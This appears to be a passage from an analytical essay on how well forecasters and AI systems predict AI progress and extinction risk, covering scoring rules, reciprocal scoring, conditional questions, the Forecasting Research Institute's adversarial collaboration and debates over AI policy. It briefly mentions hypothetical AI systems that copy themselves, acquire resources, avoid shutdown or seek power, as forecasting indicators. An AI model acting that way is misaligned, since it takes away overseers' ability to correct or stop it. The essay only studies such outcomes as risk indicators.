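Forecasters also underestimated AI progress outside the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress, and the true result on the MATH benchmark was in the "far right tail" of what they had thought possible.

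More recent forecasts of benchmarks have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
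| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Predicting no change would have been badly wrong on the benchmarks, so these forecasters showed some skill. Results from OpenAI's o3 model helped them somewhat, raising the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% around the time of the survey.

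They did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' danger. Their median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. An AI catastrophe would be an effect in the world, so accuracy on benchmarks may overstate how well people can foresee one.

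Survey respondents who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. As in the XPT, a year or more of results did not show whose long-run view was better. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so their scores don't show how sceptics would have done.

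The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually provide a larger test, but most of its questions have yet to resolve. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides one early check. Between 20 April and 11 May, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the best system could manage tasks of 1.5 hours. The median predictions were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organization METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Almost all the progress that forecasters had expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks.

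Superforecasters may no longer be as skeptical of AI progress as they were in 2022. Their median date for an AI system that can do eight-hour tasks is 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. FRI also asked panelists how much AI would change society by 2040, and over nine months the superforecasters raised their answers about twice as much as the experts did. Part of forecasting well is revising a view after being wrong, so the fact that superforecasters once underestimated AI doesn't mean they will keep doing so.

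The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the researchers hope to identify the panelists who forecast AI most accurately and see what those panelists believe about other topics. This would repeat the XPT comparison, but with accuracy judged only on AI questions.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now forecast too, which provides a new test of how far people will trust a forecasting record. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future*, reported results from ForecastBench, which tests AI models and people on yes-or-no questions. Adjusted for question difficulty, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101 (lower is better). The best model had improved from 0.131 in less than two years. If that trend continued, models would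 match superforecasters in November 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028.

The comparison was indirect because the best model and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. That model also largely copied the market prices supplied with some questions. But Bastani and colleagues point out that their models had no access to news and would probably have done better with it.

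By July 2026 AI systems were very close to the best human forecasters. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes systems that guide a model such as Claude or ChatGPT through research and calculation. A system from the company Preseen came third, behind two people, in the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions. Alexander estimated that the best systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's main scale, against 36 for its professional forecasters, and that they were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would catch up around the new year, so in late 2026 the best systems are probably about as good as the best people at short-run questions.

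Alexander asked two of these systems for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centre activity. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. These estimates were unwelcome because his movement has put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that the systems were unlikely to be good at this kind of question, and he kept his hopes for a treaty. He admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about people who fail to trust AI forecasters.

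He gave two reasons. Forecasters have proved themselves on questions such as who will win the next election, but there is much less evidence that they can predict strange, society-wide events in the distant future. AI experts have also beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. The XPT supports the second reason, but its evidence concerned benchmark scores, while whether two governments sign a treaty is a question about diplomacy, which tournaments have often tested. The agreement between the two systems adds little evidence, since they may rely on similar models and make the same mistakes.

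Alexander may be right to discount the 1% and the 2.2%. But if a treaty is outside the range of questions on which forecasters have been tested, human extinction is much further outside it, because nobody has ever scored a forecast of anything similar. Someone who accepts his reason for discounting those figures cannot then use superforecasters' track records to support a low estimate of AI risk, or anyone else's to support a high one. People can guard against applying the rule selectively by deciding whether a question is within a forecaster's range before they see the forecast.

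### How much a weak record should count

Defenders have a good reply even without claiming that skill carries over intact. They can say that a record on AI progress is weak evidence about AI catastrophe but better than none, and that people have to listen to somebody. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving the best forecasters no weight would mean being certain that some sudden break had made their entire record irrelevant, and nobody has grounds for such certainty.

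This is right, but the weight could be very small. A reader might start by trusting the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% equally, average them on a logarithmic scale to get 1.1%, and then learn that the experts did better on the XPT's AI questions.

| How the reader treats the four AI questions | Weight on the experts | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 50% | 1.1% |
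| As one test, with a 1 in 5 chance of being relevant | 55% | 1.2% |
| As one test, fully relevant | 74% | 1.8% |
| As four independent tests, fully relevant | 98% | 2.9% |

The same record can leave the estimate almost unchanged or nearly triple it, depending on how relevant short-run accuracy is assumed to be. The smallest increase seems more reasonable than the largest, since the four outcomes were closely related and none was about catastrophe. But no study has measured that relevance, so the reader has to guess.

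A record on AI progress also measures skill on the wrong part of the problem. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises already gave an 80% chance that the powerful systems he describes would be feasible by 2070. If they underestimated progress and should have said 100%, their overall risk estimate would rise only from 0.21% to 0.26%. It was low mainly because they expected people to prevent serious damage or recover from it, and benchmark scores do not test that expectation. Faster progress might leave less time to prepare, which would also raise the probabilities of the later premises, but predicting the mathematics results correctly does not show that a forecaster can judge by how much.

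Questions about those later steps would be more useful. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not, and had them look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most. The answers would be evidence about AI itself, even if nobody forecast them well. Forecasting these questions would also give forecasters a record on some of the points that divide them, such as how governments and companies respond when an AI system does serious harm.

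## Whether a track record can reveal errors about rare catastrophes

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if forecasters built up a long record on AI accidents and government responses to them, it could not expose someone who overstates rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster puts AI extinction at 1% and another at 1 in a million. If the first has the better record, they may only be slightly better at judging everyday events, and their estimates of rare disasters could still be thousands of times too high.

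### The case for a hundred million questions

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, each with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Both know the true probabilities. F reports them exactly, but G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million questions for F, the better forecaster, to have a 95% chance of a better average score under logarithmic scoring, and around a trillion under Brier scoring.

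Their reasoning, with ε standing for G's floor of 0.01, goes as follows:

1. F and G give different answers only when the true probability is below ε, which happens on a fraction ε of the questions, or 1 in 100.
2. On those questions, F's expected advantage is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all questions, the advantage is therefore proportional to ε² and ε³, or about 0.0001 and 0.000001.
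4. Luck makes scores vary from question to question, with a variance of about 0.1 under either rule. The average of *N* scores therefore has a typical error of √(0.1/*N*).
5. This error has to be much smaller than F's advantage. That requires *N* to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, which is a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which is a trillion.

The algebra is sound but leaves out constants. Restoring them gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion questions, so the original figures are, if anything, too low.

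### When both forecasters answer the same questions

The numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If both forecast the same event, which has a 60% chance, both say 60% and get the same score whatever happens. If they forecast two different events, each with a 60% chance, one may happen and the other not, and their scores will then differ by luck alone. In the thought experiment, 99% of the questions don't help distinguish F from G but add nearly all the noise.

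Tournaments can remove this noise by asking everyone the same questions. The calculation that follows is original, and keeps Narayanan and Kapoor's other assumptions. If an event has a true probability *p* below 1%, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is

*p* ln(*p*/0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.99).

For true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, this averages about 0.0025 per question. The variance of the gap between the two forecasters' scores is also about 0.0025, which makes its standard deviation 0.05. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected gap is 1.645 times the typical error of the average:

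*N* = (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100

The errors are lopsided, not bell-shaped as this formula assumes, because F gains a little on most questions and can lose a lot on the few where the event happens. With 1,100 questions, F is actually ahead about 93% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 1,400. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so a general set would need 110,000 to 140,000 questions to include that many. Organizers who want to test this skill can ask about rare events instead.

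| Score | Different questions | Same questions, all kinds | Same questions, rare events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | about 2 billion | about 140,000 | about 1,400 |
| Brier | about 2 trillion | 80,000 to 100,000 | 800 to 1,000 |

A simpler test needs no second forecaster. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and those estimates are right, the chance that none of the events happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If none happens, that is good reason to suspect that the forecaster's estimates are too high. The same arithmetic works for other probabilities.

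| Stated probability | Questions without a single event that would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 100 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.38% | about 790 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A few hundred or a few thousand questions can reveal when a forecaster says 1% for events whose true probability is far lower, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that a habit of overstating rare risks is "empirically undetectable". Most tournaments have fewer questions, but asking that many is practical.

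Much of their objection still holds after the correction. Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million takes tens of thousands of questions. Unlike F and G, real forecasters also differ on common events, so organizers would have to score the rare events separately to keep errors about common events from hiding errors about rare ones.

The bigger difficulty is finding questions that resemble AI extinction, because nobody has even one comparable case. With 200 independent cases, counting would easily settle the dispute between the XPT's two medians, since the AI experts' 3% implies about six events and the superforecasters' 0.38% implies fewer than one. Organizers could ask whether each of 300 banks will fail within a year, but a single financial crisis could bring down dozens of them, so the questions would amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests. Doing well on them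 would also show only that a forecaster does not exaggerate the risk of bank failures.

### Do scoring rules reward high estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring encourages forecasters to exaggerate the risk of rare events. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for forecasting 0% if the event then happens, but only a small penalty for going too high on a rare event. They conclude that a forecaster with only a rough idea of the risk should rationally report the higher end of the range.

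Zero is a special case, however. For less extreme mistakes, the logarithmic score penalizes overestimates more on average than underestimates by the same factor. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, someone who says 1% scores worse than someone who says 0.1% by an average of 0.0067 per question, while someone who says 0.01% scores worse by only 0.0014. Under the Brier score, the average penalty for the overestimate is 100 times the penalty for the underestimate.

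Forecasts that are too low are penalized rarely but heavily, which may lead a cautious forecaster to shade upwards. A forecaster who wants to win a short tournament has the opposite incentive, because the rare events probably won't happen and the lowest numbers will score best. The incentive to go low is even stronger for extinction. Nobody would be left to impose the infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of 0%, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would say 0%.

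Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of the claim in a note. They say a proper scoring rule leads a forecaster with a range of possible values in mind to report the mean of that range, although the median may be closer to what people understand by a "true belief". This is correct, and the mean and median can be far apart. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 0.37%. The expected score depends on these three values only through their mean, so reporting 0.37% gives the best expected score, and reporting 1% would give a worse one.

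A decision based on expected costs and benefits depends on the mean, 0.37%, although that figure may seem misleading because this person thinks the risk is probably 0.1% or less. For a safety measure that would prevent $1 trillion of harm, the expected benefit is $3.7 billion using the mean, but only $1 billion using the median of 0.1%.

The geometric average, which averages on a logarithmic scale, is often close to the median but can be badly wrong here. A comment on *Dissolving AI Risk* gives an extreme example. If there is a 99% chance that disaster is certain and a 1% chance that it is impossible, the ordinary average is 99%, but the geometric average is zero.

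Still, the mean depends heavily on the top of the range, where there is usually the least evidence. If the person in the example changes the highest value from 1% to 10%, the median stays at 0.1% but the mean rises to 3.4%. That rise is about as large as the gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians in the XPT. A forecaster who publishes a mean should therefore also publish the range used to calculate it.

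*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. Suppose a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that may or may not have stars. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star, and the "plausibility" is 4/6, because four sides could have one. The gap between the two numbers shows how much is unknown, but forecasts in this form are harder to prove wrong. A forecaster who gives AI extinction a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 can never be wrong, but gives a government no information about the risk.

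### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. Researchers hope reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for some of its long-run questions, will make forecasters converge on the most accurate answer.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with one another could converge on an answer other than the most accurate one. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if all three agree. They could all answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on the same answer, none of them gains by changing it. They would no longer settle on the first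 two answers if everyone knew that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and if everyone who does it expected the others who do it to reach the same result.

The second condition clearly fails for AI extinction. The XPT's experts and superforecasters worked on the question for months and still differed by a factor of eight. If forecasters expect to be compared with others in their own group, an expert could sensibly answer 3% and a superforecaster 0.38%, and both could win prizes indefinitely.

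A formal version of the argument shows what happens to people who disagree with the majority. A forecaster wants to be close both to the truth and to the others' average, and gives these aims weights α and π. The organizer can raise π by offering a bigger prize. If the forecaster believes that the right number is *t* and expects the others to average *m*, the best report is

(α*t* + π*m*) / (α + π).

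Suppose an employee of an AI company believes that the risk is 10%, expects everyone else to say 1%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about the truth. The employee will report 3.25%. Karger and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that each person's information is unbiased, so that nobody has reason to expect the others to be wrong. They also suggest large teams that share what they know, to stop forecasters from ignoring private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure published article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, but this reasoning doesn't work for a company secret.

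They tested the method in June 2021 on questions about the weather, oil prices, the stock market and COVID-19 that would resolve on the last day of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes under Brier scoring and the second under reciprocal scoring, while the third knew that their accuracy would not matter. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so lower numbers are better.

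| Group | Best guesses | Full ranges of answers |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well on best guesses as scoring against the truth. When people also had to give ranges, it had about two-thirds of the advantage that Brier scoring had over no scoring. The result is encouraging for short-run questions, since people spent about as much time under either method.

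But in that test, people in the reciprocal group had to predict the answers of superforecasters, who were competing for a prize for being close to the real outcome. The prize gave the superforecasters a reason to be accurate, and no test on AI extinction can offer one like it. When nobody will ever score the answers being predicted, a group that shares a mistake will reward its members for repeating it.

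In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues think their recommendations hold up well in hindsight. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a setting in which reciprocal scoring matched traditional methods, but the direct comparison with traditional scoring came from the first study. Nobody can observe how many Americans would have died under a policy that the government did not adopt, so the teams' agreement shows that the method gives consistent answers but does not show that those answers are right.

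Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that forecasters can now look up the XPT medians. In a future tournament, the easiest way to predict other forecasters' estimates would be to start from those medians and adjust them slightly. Estimates might then converge without any new evidence about AI, and readers could mistake the agreement for progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT participants who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This might mean that perceptive people see less danger, but the skill is hard to interpret because superforecasters outnumbered experts by the end and people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with a typical superforecaster's views could have predicted the group well without any special insight into AI.

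### Questions about early warning signs

Conditional questions link the distant outcome to something people can check sooner. A forecaster estimates the chance of a warning sign by 2030, then the chance of catastrophe if the sign appears and if it does not. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe someone who puts the risk at 1% and gives a certain sign a 20% chance. Their estimate would rise to 3.37% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.41% if it did not. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%.

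Anyone can score the 20% forecast in 2030. Researchers can also check whether the forecaster then moves to 3.37% or 0.41% as promised, which would expose people who never change their minds, but they can't check whether either figure is right. A forecaster could predict every warning sign perfectly and always update as promised, yet be wrong about how much the signs matter.

Most popular forecasting questions about AI would hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about plausible events that would change their estimates of this risk, then turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters judged how much they would learn from each question, based on how likely the event was and how much it would change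 their estimates. The table compares some of these questions with popular ones from forecasting sites. A score of 100% would mean that the answer to a question was as informative as knowing whether AI will cause extinction.

| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of rights or property | Interviews | 3.55% |
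| Developers have to disable an AI system that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| A computer passes a version of the Turing test | Forecasting site | 0.27% |
| AI reaches "human-machine intelligence parity" | Forecasting site | 0.14% |

On average, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones. That comparison is a little unfair to the forecasting sites, because their users choose questions for many reasons, while the researchers were looking for informative ones. It also depends on eight people's guesses about how they would react. But the very low score for intelligence parity supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that a confident forecast about it has little bearing on policy.

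The best questions are also concrete. The question about rights and property would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) presented four of the most informative indicators to the public, along with the extinction question.

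Governments need to be careful with forecasts that are conditional on a policy. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who expects more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks than if it does not. The forecaster may be sure that masks save lives but think that governments require them only in severe epidemics. Likewise, someone might give AI catastrophe a higher probability if countries pass strict AI laws, because they expect such laws to follow frightening accidents. A minister could easily misread that as a prediction that the laws would cause harm. Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This makes the question clearer but impossible to score, because we can observe only one history.

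### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the XPT with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10%. Over eight weeks, participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's position. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

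The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of this small convergence was a response to news. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The project is fairly good evidence that the dispute is not a simple misunderstanding, since the participants could summarize one another's arguments well, but it cannot show which side is right. The sceptics' resistance is also weak evidence against the arguments they heard, because the organizers chose the sceptics for their low estimates. If a random group of superforecasters remained unpersuaded after 80 hours, that would be a stronger sign that the arguments are weak.

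Participants and organizers produced about 250 ideas for questions that might divide the two sides by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Finding one would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while finding none would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

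More of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The factor of 170 between the two groups' risk estimates for 2100 therefore largely reflects a disagreement about timing, although the thousand-year question also covered less extreme harms.

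The outcome was hard to define as well as to forecast. Josh Rosenberg, posting as Jhrosenberg, explained that the team had wanted to include the loss of humanity's long-term potential but could not write satisfactory criteria for it. They settled on extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. If such a collapse began in 2090, many people might survive to score the forecasts, but they could not confirm the outcome for a million years.

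Both groups also said they would learn a great deal from whether their own peers became more or less worried by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only after learning something important. It is sensible for one person to reason this way, but if most of a group does, a few early changes of mind could set off many more, and an observer who counted those changes would greatly overestimate how much new evidence there had been.

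## Replies to the argument that AI extinction probabilities should not guide policy

After eight weeks of discussion, the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration still gave very different estimates of the risk. A government that acts on either side's estimate relies on a number that many well-informed people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes such estimates unfit to justify laws that restrict people's freedom. They also argue that the estimates are probably too high, and that those who want restrictions must prove their case.

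### Justifying restrictions to the public

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that someone who gives odds on a horse race owes nobody a reason, because anyone can ignore them. People can't ignore a law. The argument has three steps:

1. In a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
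2. Reasonable people can reject any particular estimate of the extinction risk from AI, because it has no past cases or accepted theory behind it.
3. The state should therefore not limit people's freedom because of such an estimate.

Their main example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would mostly burden the people and companies that benefit from these models, and a government would have to persuade them to accept it because of a speculative future risk.

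Taken literally, the first step would rule out much ordinary safety regulation. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes how regulators came to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents. In 1966, experts recognized that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers around it. Regulators then had to use numbers to argue that severe accidents were possible but improbable enough to accept. One adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The resulting 1975 report drew intense criticism, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But its assumptions were explicit, so reviewers could criticize the data, the models and the margins of error separately.

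Reactor engineers had data on how often pumps and valves fail, and nothing similar exists for AI extinction. The case is more useful as an example of regulators using contested odds to let reactors run. People who lived nearby had to accept the risk even if they thought the odds were too optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects people from restrictions but not from dangers that others create. They could answer that a state needs a stronger reason to stop people than to leave them alone. Most liberals agree but make an exception for conduct that endangers others, and the two sides disagree about whether AI development does so.

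US law has a milder version of the test. Courts can strike down an agency's rule if the agency has not given a reasoned explanation for it, but the explanation doesn't have to convince every reasonable person. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how administrative law and the First and Fourteenth Amendments would expose a licensing system for AI models to legal challenge.

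Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasters should explain their process and evidence clearly, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. They praise the XPT for doing this, and think governments should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' numbers. But the XPT's published reasons did not persuade them. They found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

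A published rationale must therefore include evidence that a doubter would accept. This is fairly easy for some measures. A government can justify making companies report accidents by pointing to past accidents, without mentioning extinction. A ban on open models would need much stronger evidence, and neither the XPT's medians nor the reasons behind them provide it.

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added, in a longer essay for the Knight Institute called *AI as Normal Technology*, that many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill because they thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. This shows that a law can lose support when its justification is weak. But the claim rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's own experience of the debate, and it doesn't show that the opponents were right.

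### Do forecasters lean towards high or low estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why estimates may be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that can reasonably fear it will change the world for the worse. Among AI safety researchers, they write, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. People who worry about extinction may also be more likely to take up forecasting. In most fields experience would correct these biases, but there is little evidence about AI extinction to correct them.

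The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly supports critics of the estimates, since many of its experts had ties to the effective altruism movement. But people who study the evidence and become alarmed are also likely to join groups that work on the problem, so worried people would be overrepresented in those groups even if their estimates were right.

There is also some evidence that estimates may be too low. The XPT's superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* cites a personal account of the tournament by Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, to support the view that people with very low estimates don't understand the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, though its writer admits this view may be biased. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses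 a model in which humanity survives if at least one of several layers of protection holds. Grossi argues that someone with no opinion about the layers should put the chance of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the layers are related.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a note why they don't discuss downward bias. They find the reasons to expect it less persuasive. They also argue that the burden of evidence is asymmetric, and that high estimates need scrutiny because people are using them to argue for laws that restrict freedom. They would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to argue for restrictions.

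Requiring advocates of restriction to make their case first is a reasonable rule for passing laws, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk. Suppose an estimate of 3% is five times too high because of who gave it, and three times too low because they underestimated AI progress. Correcting only the first error gives 0.6%, while correcting both gives 1.8%. A government that looked only for errors in one direction would get a biased estimate.

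### Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against multiplying a small probability by an enormous harm. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice. By the same reasoning, if extinction is infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, preventing it should be everyone's top priority, however small the risk.

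The comparison to Pascal's wager works against arguments that rely on infinite values, but the argument for acting on AI risk doesn't need them, and most estimates of the risk are not tiny. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk of a catastrophe on this scale would justify drastic measures, but their main objection is that nobody has good grounds for the 1% estimate.

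*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* mentions a familiar objection to Pascal, that many religions promise eternal bliss. If following one religion means giving up the reward another offers, the size of the reward doesn't tell anyone which to choose. A similar problem arises if restricting AI could also cause a catastrophe. The size of the harm is then a reason both for and against the restriction, and a government has to judge which effect is larger.

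### Does uncertainty cut both ways?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected in a comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy would raise it.

The 2025 Knight Institute essay argues against "nonproliferation", its term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for building it or bans on open models. These policies would leave fewer companies in the market, so many products would depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Some safety research also needs access that only the remaining companies' own researchers would have. Governments that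 relied on restrictions might neglect other defences and be unprepared when somebody stole or leaked a powerful model.

These are plausible ways for a restriction to do harm, but they don't show that the harm would exceed the benefit. The same essay concedes that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It also says it is uncertain whether AI policies will do good or harm, which is hard to reconcile with confidence that restrictions make matters worse.

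Whether a policy raises or lowers the overall risk can depend on how likely superintelligence is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a licensing law would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8% if superintelligence is coming, and raise it from 0.1% to 0.2% if it isn't. The law then reduces the overall risk if the chance of superintelligence is above about 5%, and increases it otherwise. Anyone who says the law would probably increase the risk is therefore making a rough estimate of that chance, whether or not they write it down. Narayanan and Kapoor can still fairly say that judging the direction of an effect takes less evidence than defending an exact figure.

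*Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty about AI tempts governments to delay, although delay carries its own risks. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee powerful AI and so can't wait until such AI exists. These are good arguments for hiring experts and setting up ways to monitor AI, but weaker arguments for restricting it now. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prepare, so the dispute over the burden of proof is mainly about restrictions.

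### Hickman's case for stating numbers

Molly Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) was the most detailed reply from a forecaster. Hickman was a technical product manager at Metaculus, which publishes forecasts of the kind she was defending. She disclosed this and said the views were her own. She had also worked for the Forecasting Research Institute and belongs to Samotsvety.

Hickman argues that numbers show what would change a person's mind. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise the extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened, which she calls a tenfold update. The worried person gives the attack an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%,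 having largely expected it.

The sceptic's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 risk afterwards is 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total estimate. The rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 is also thousandfold, not tenfold. Hickman's footnote to the passage only cites a Forecasting Research Institute report and doesn't resolve the problem. The table shows the risk each set of numbers implies if no attack happens, along with two possible corrections.

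| Person | Risk now | Chance of attack | Risk after an attack | Risk if no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 10% | 80% | 10.2% | 9.2% |
| Sceptic, as printed | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | less than zero |
| Sceptic, with a lower final risk | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Sceptic, with a higher starting risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

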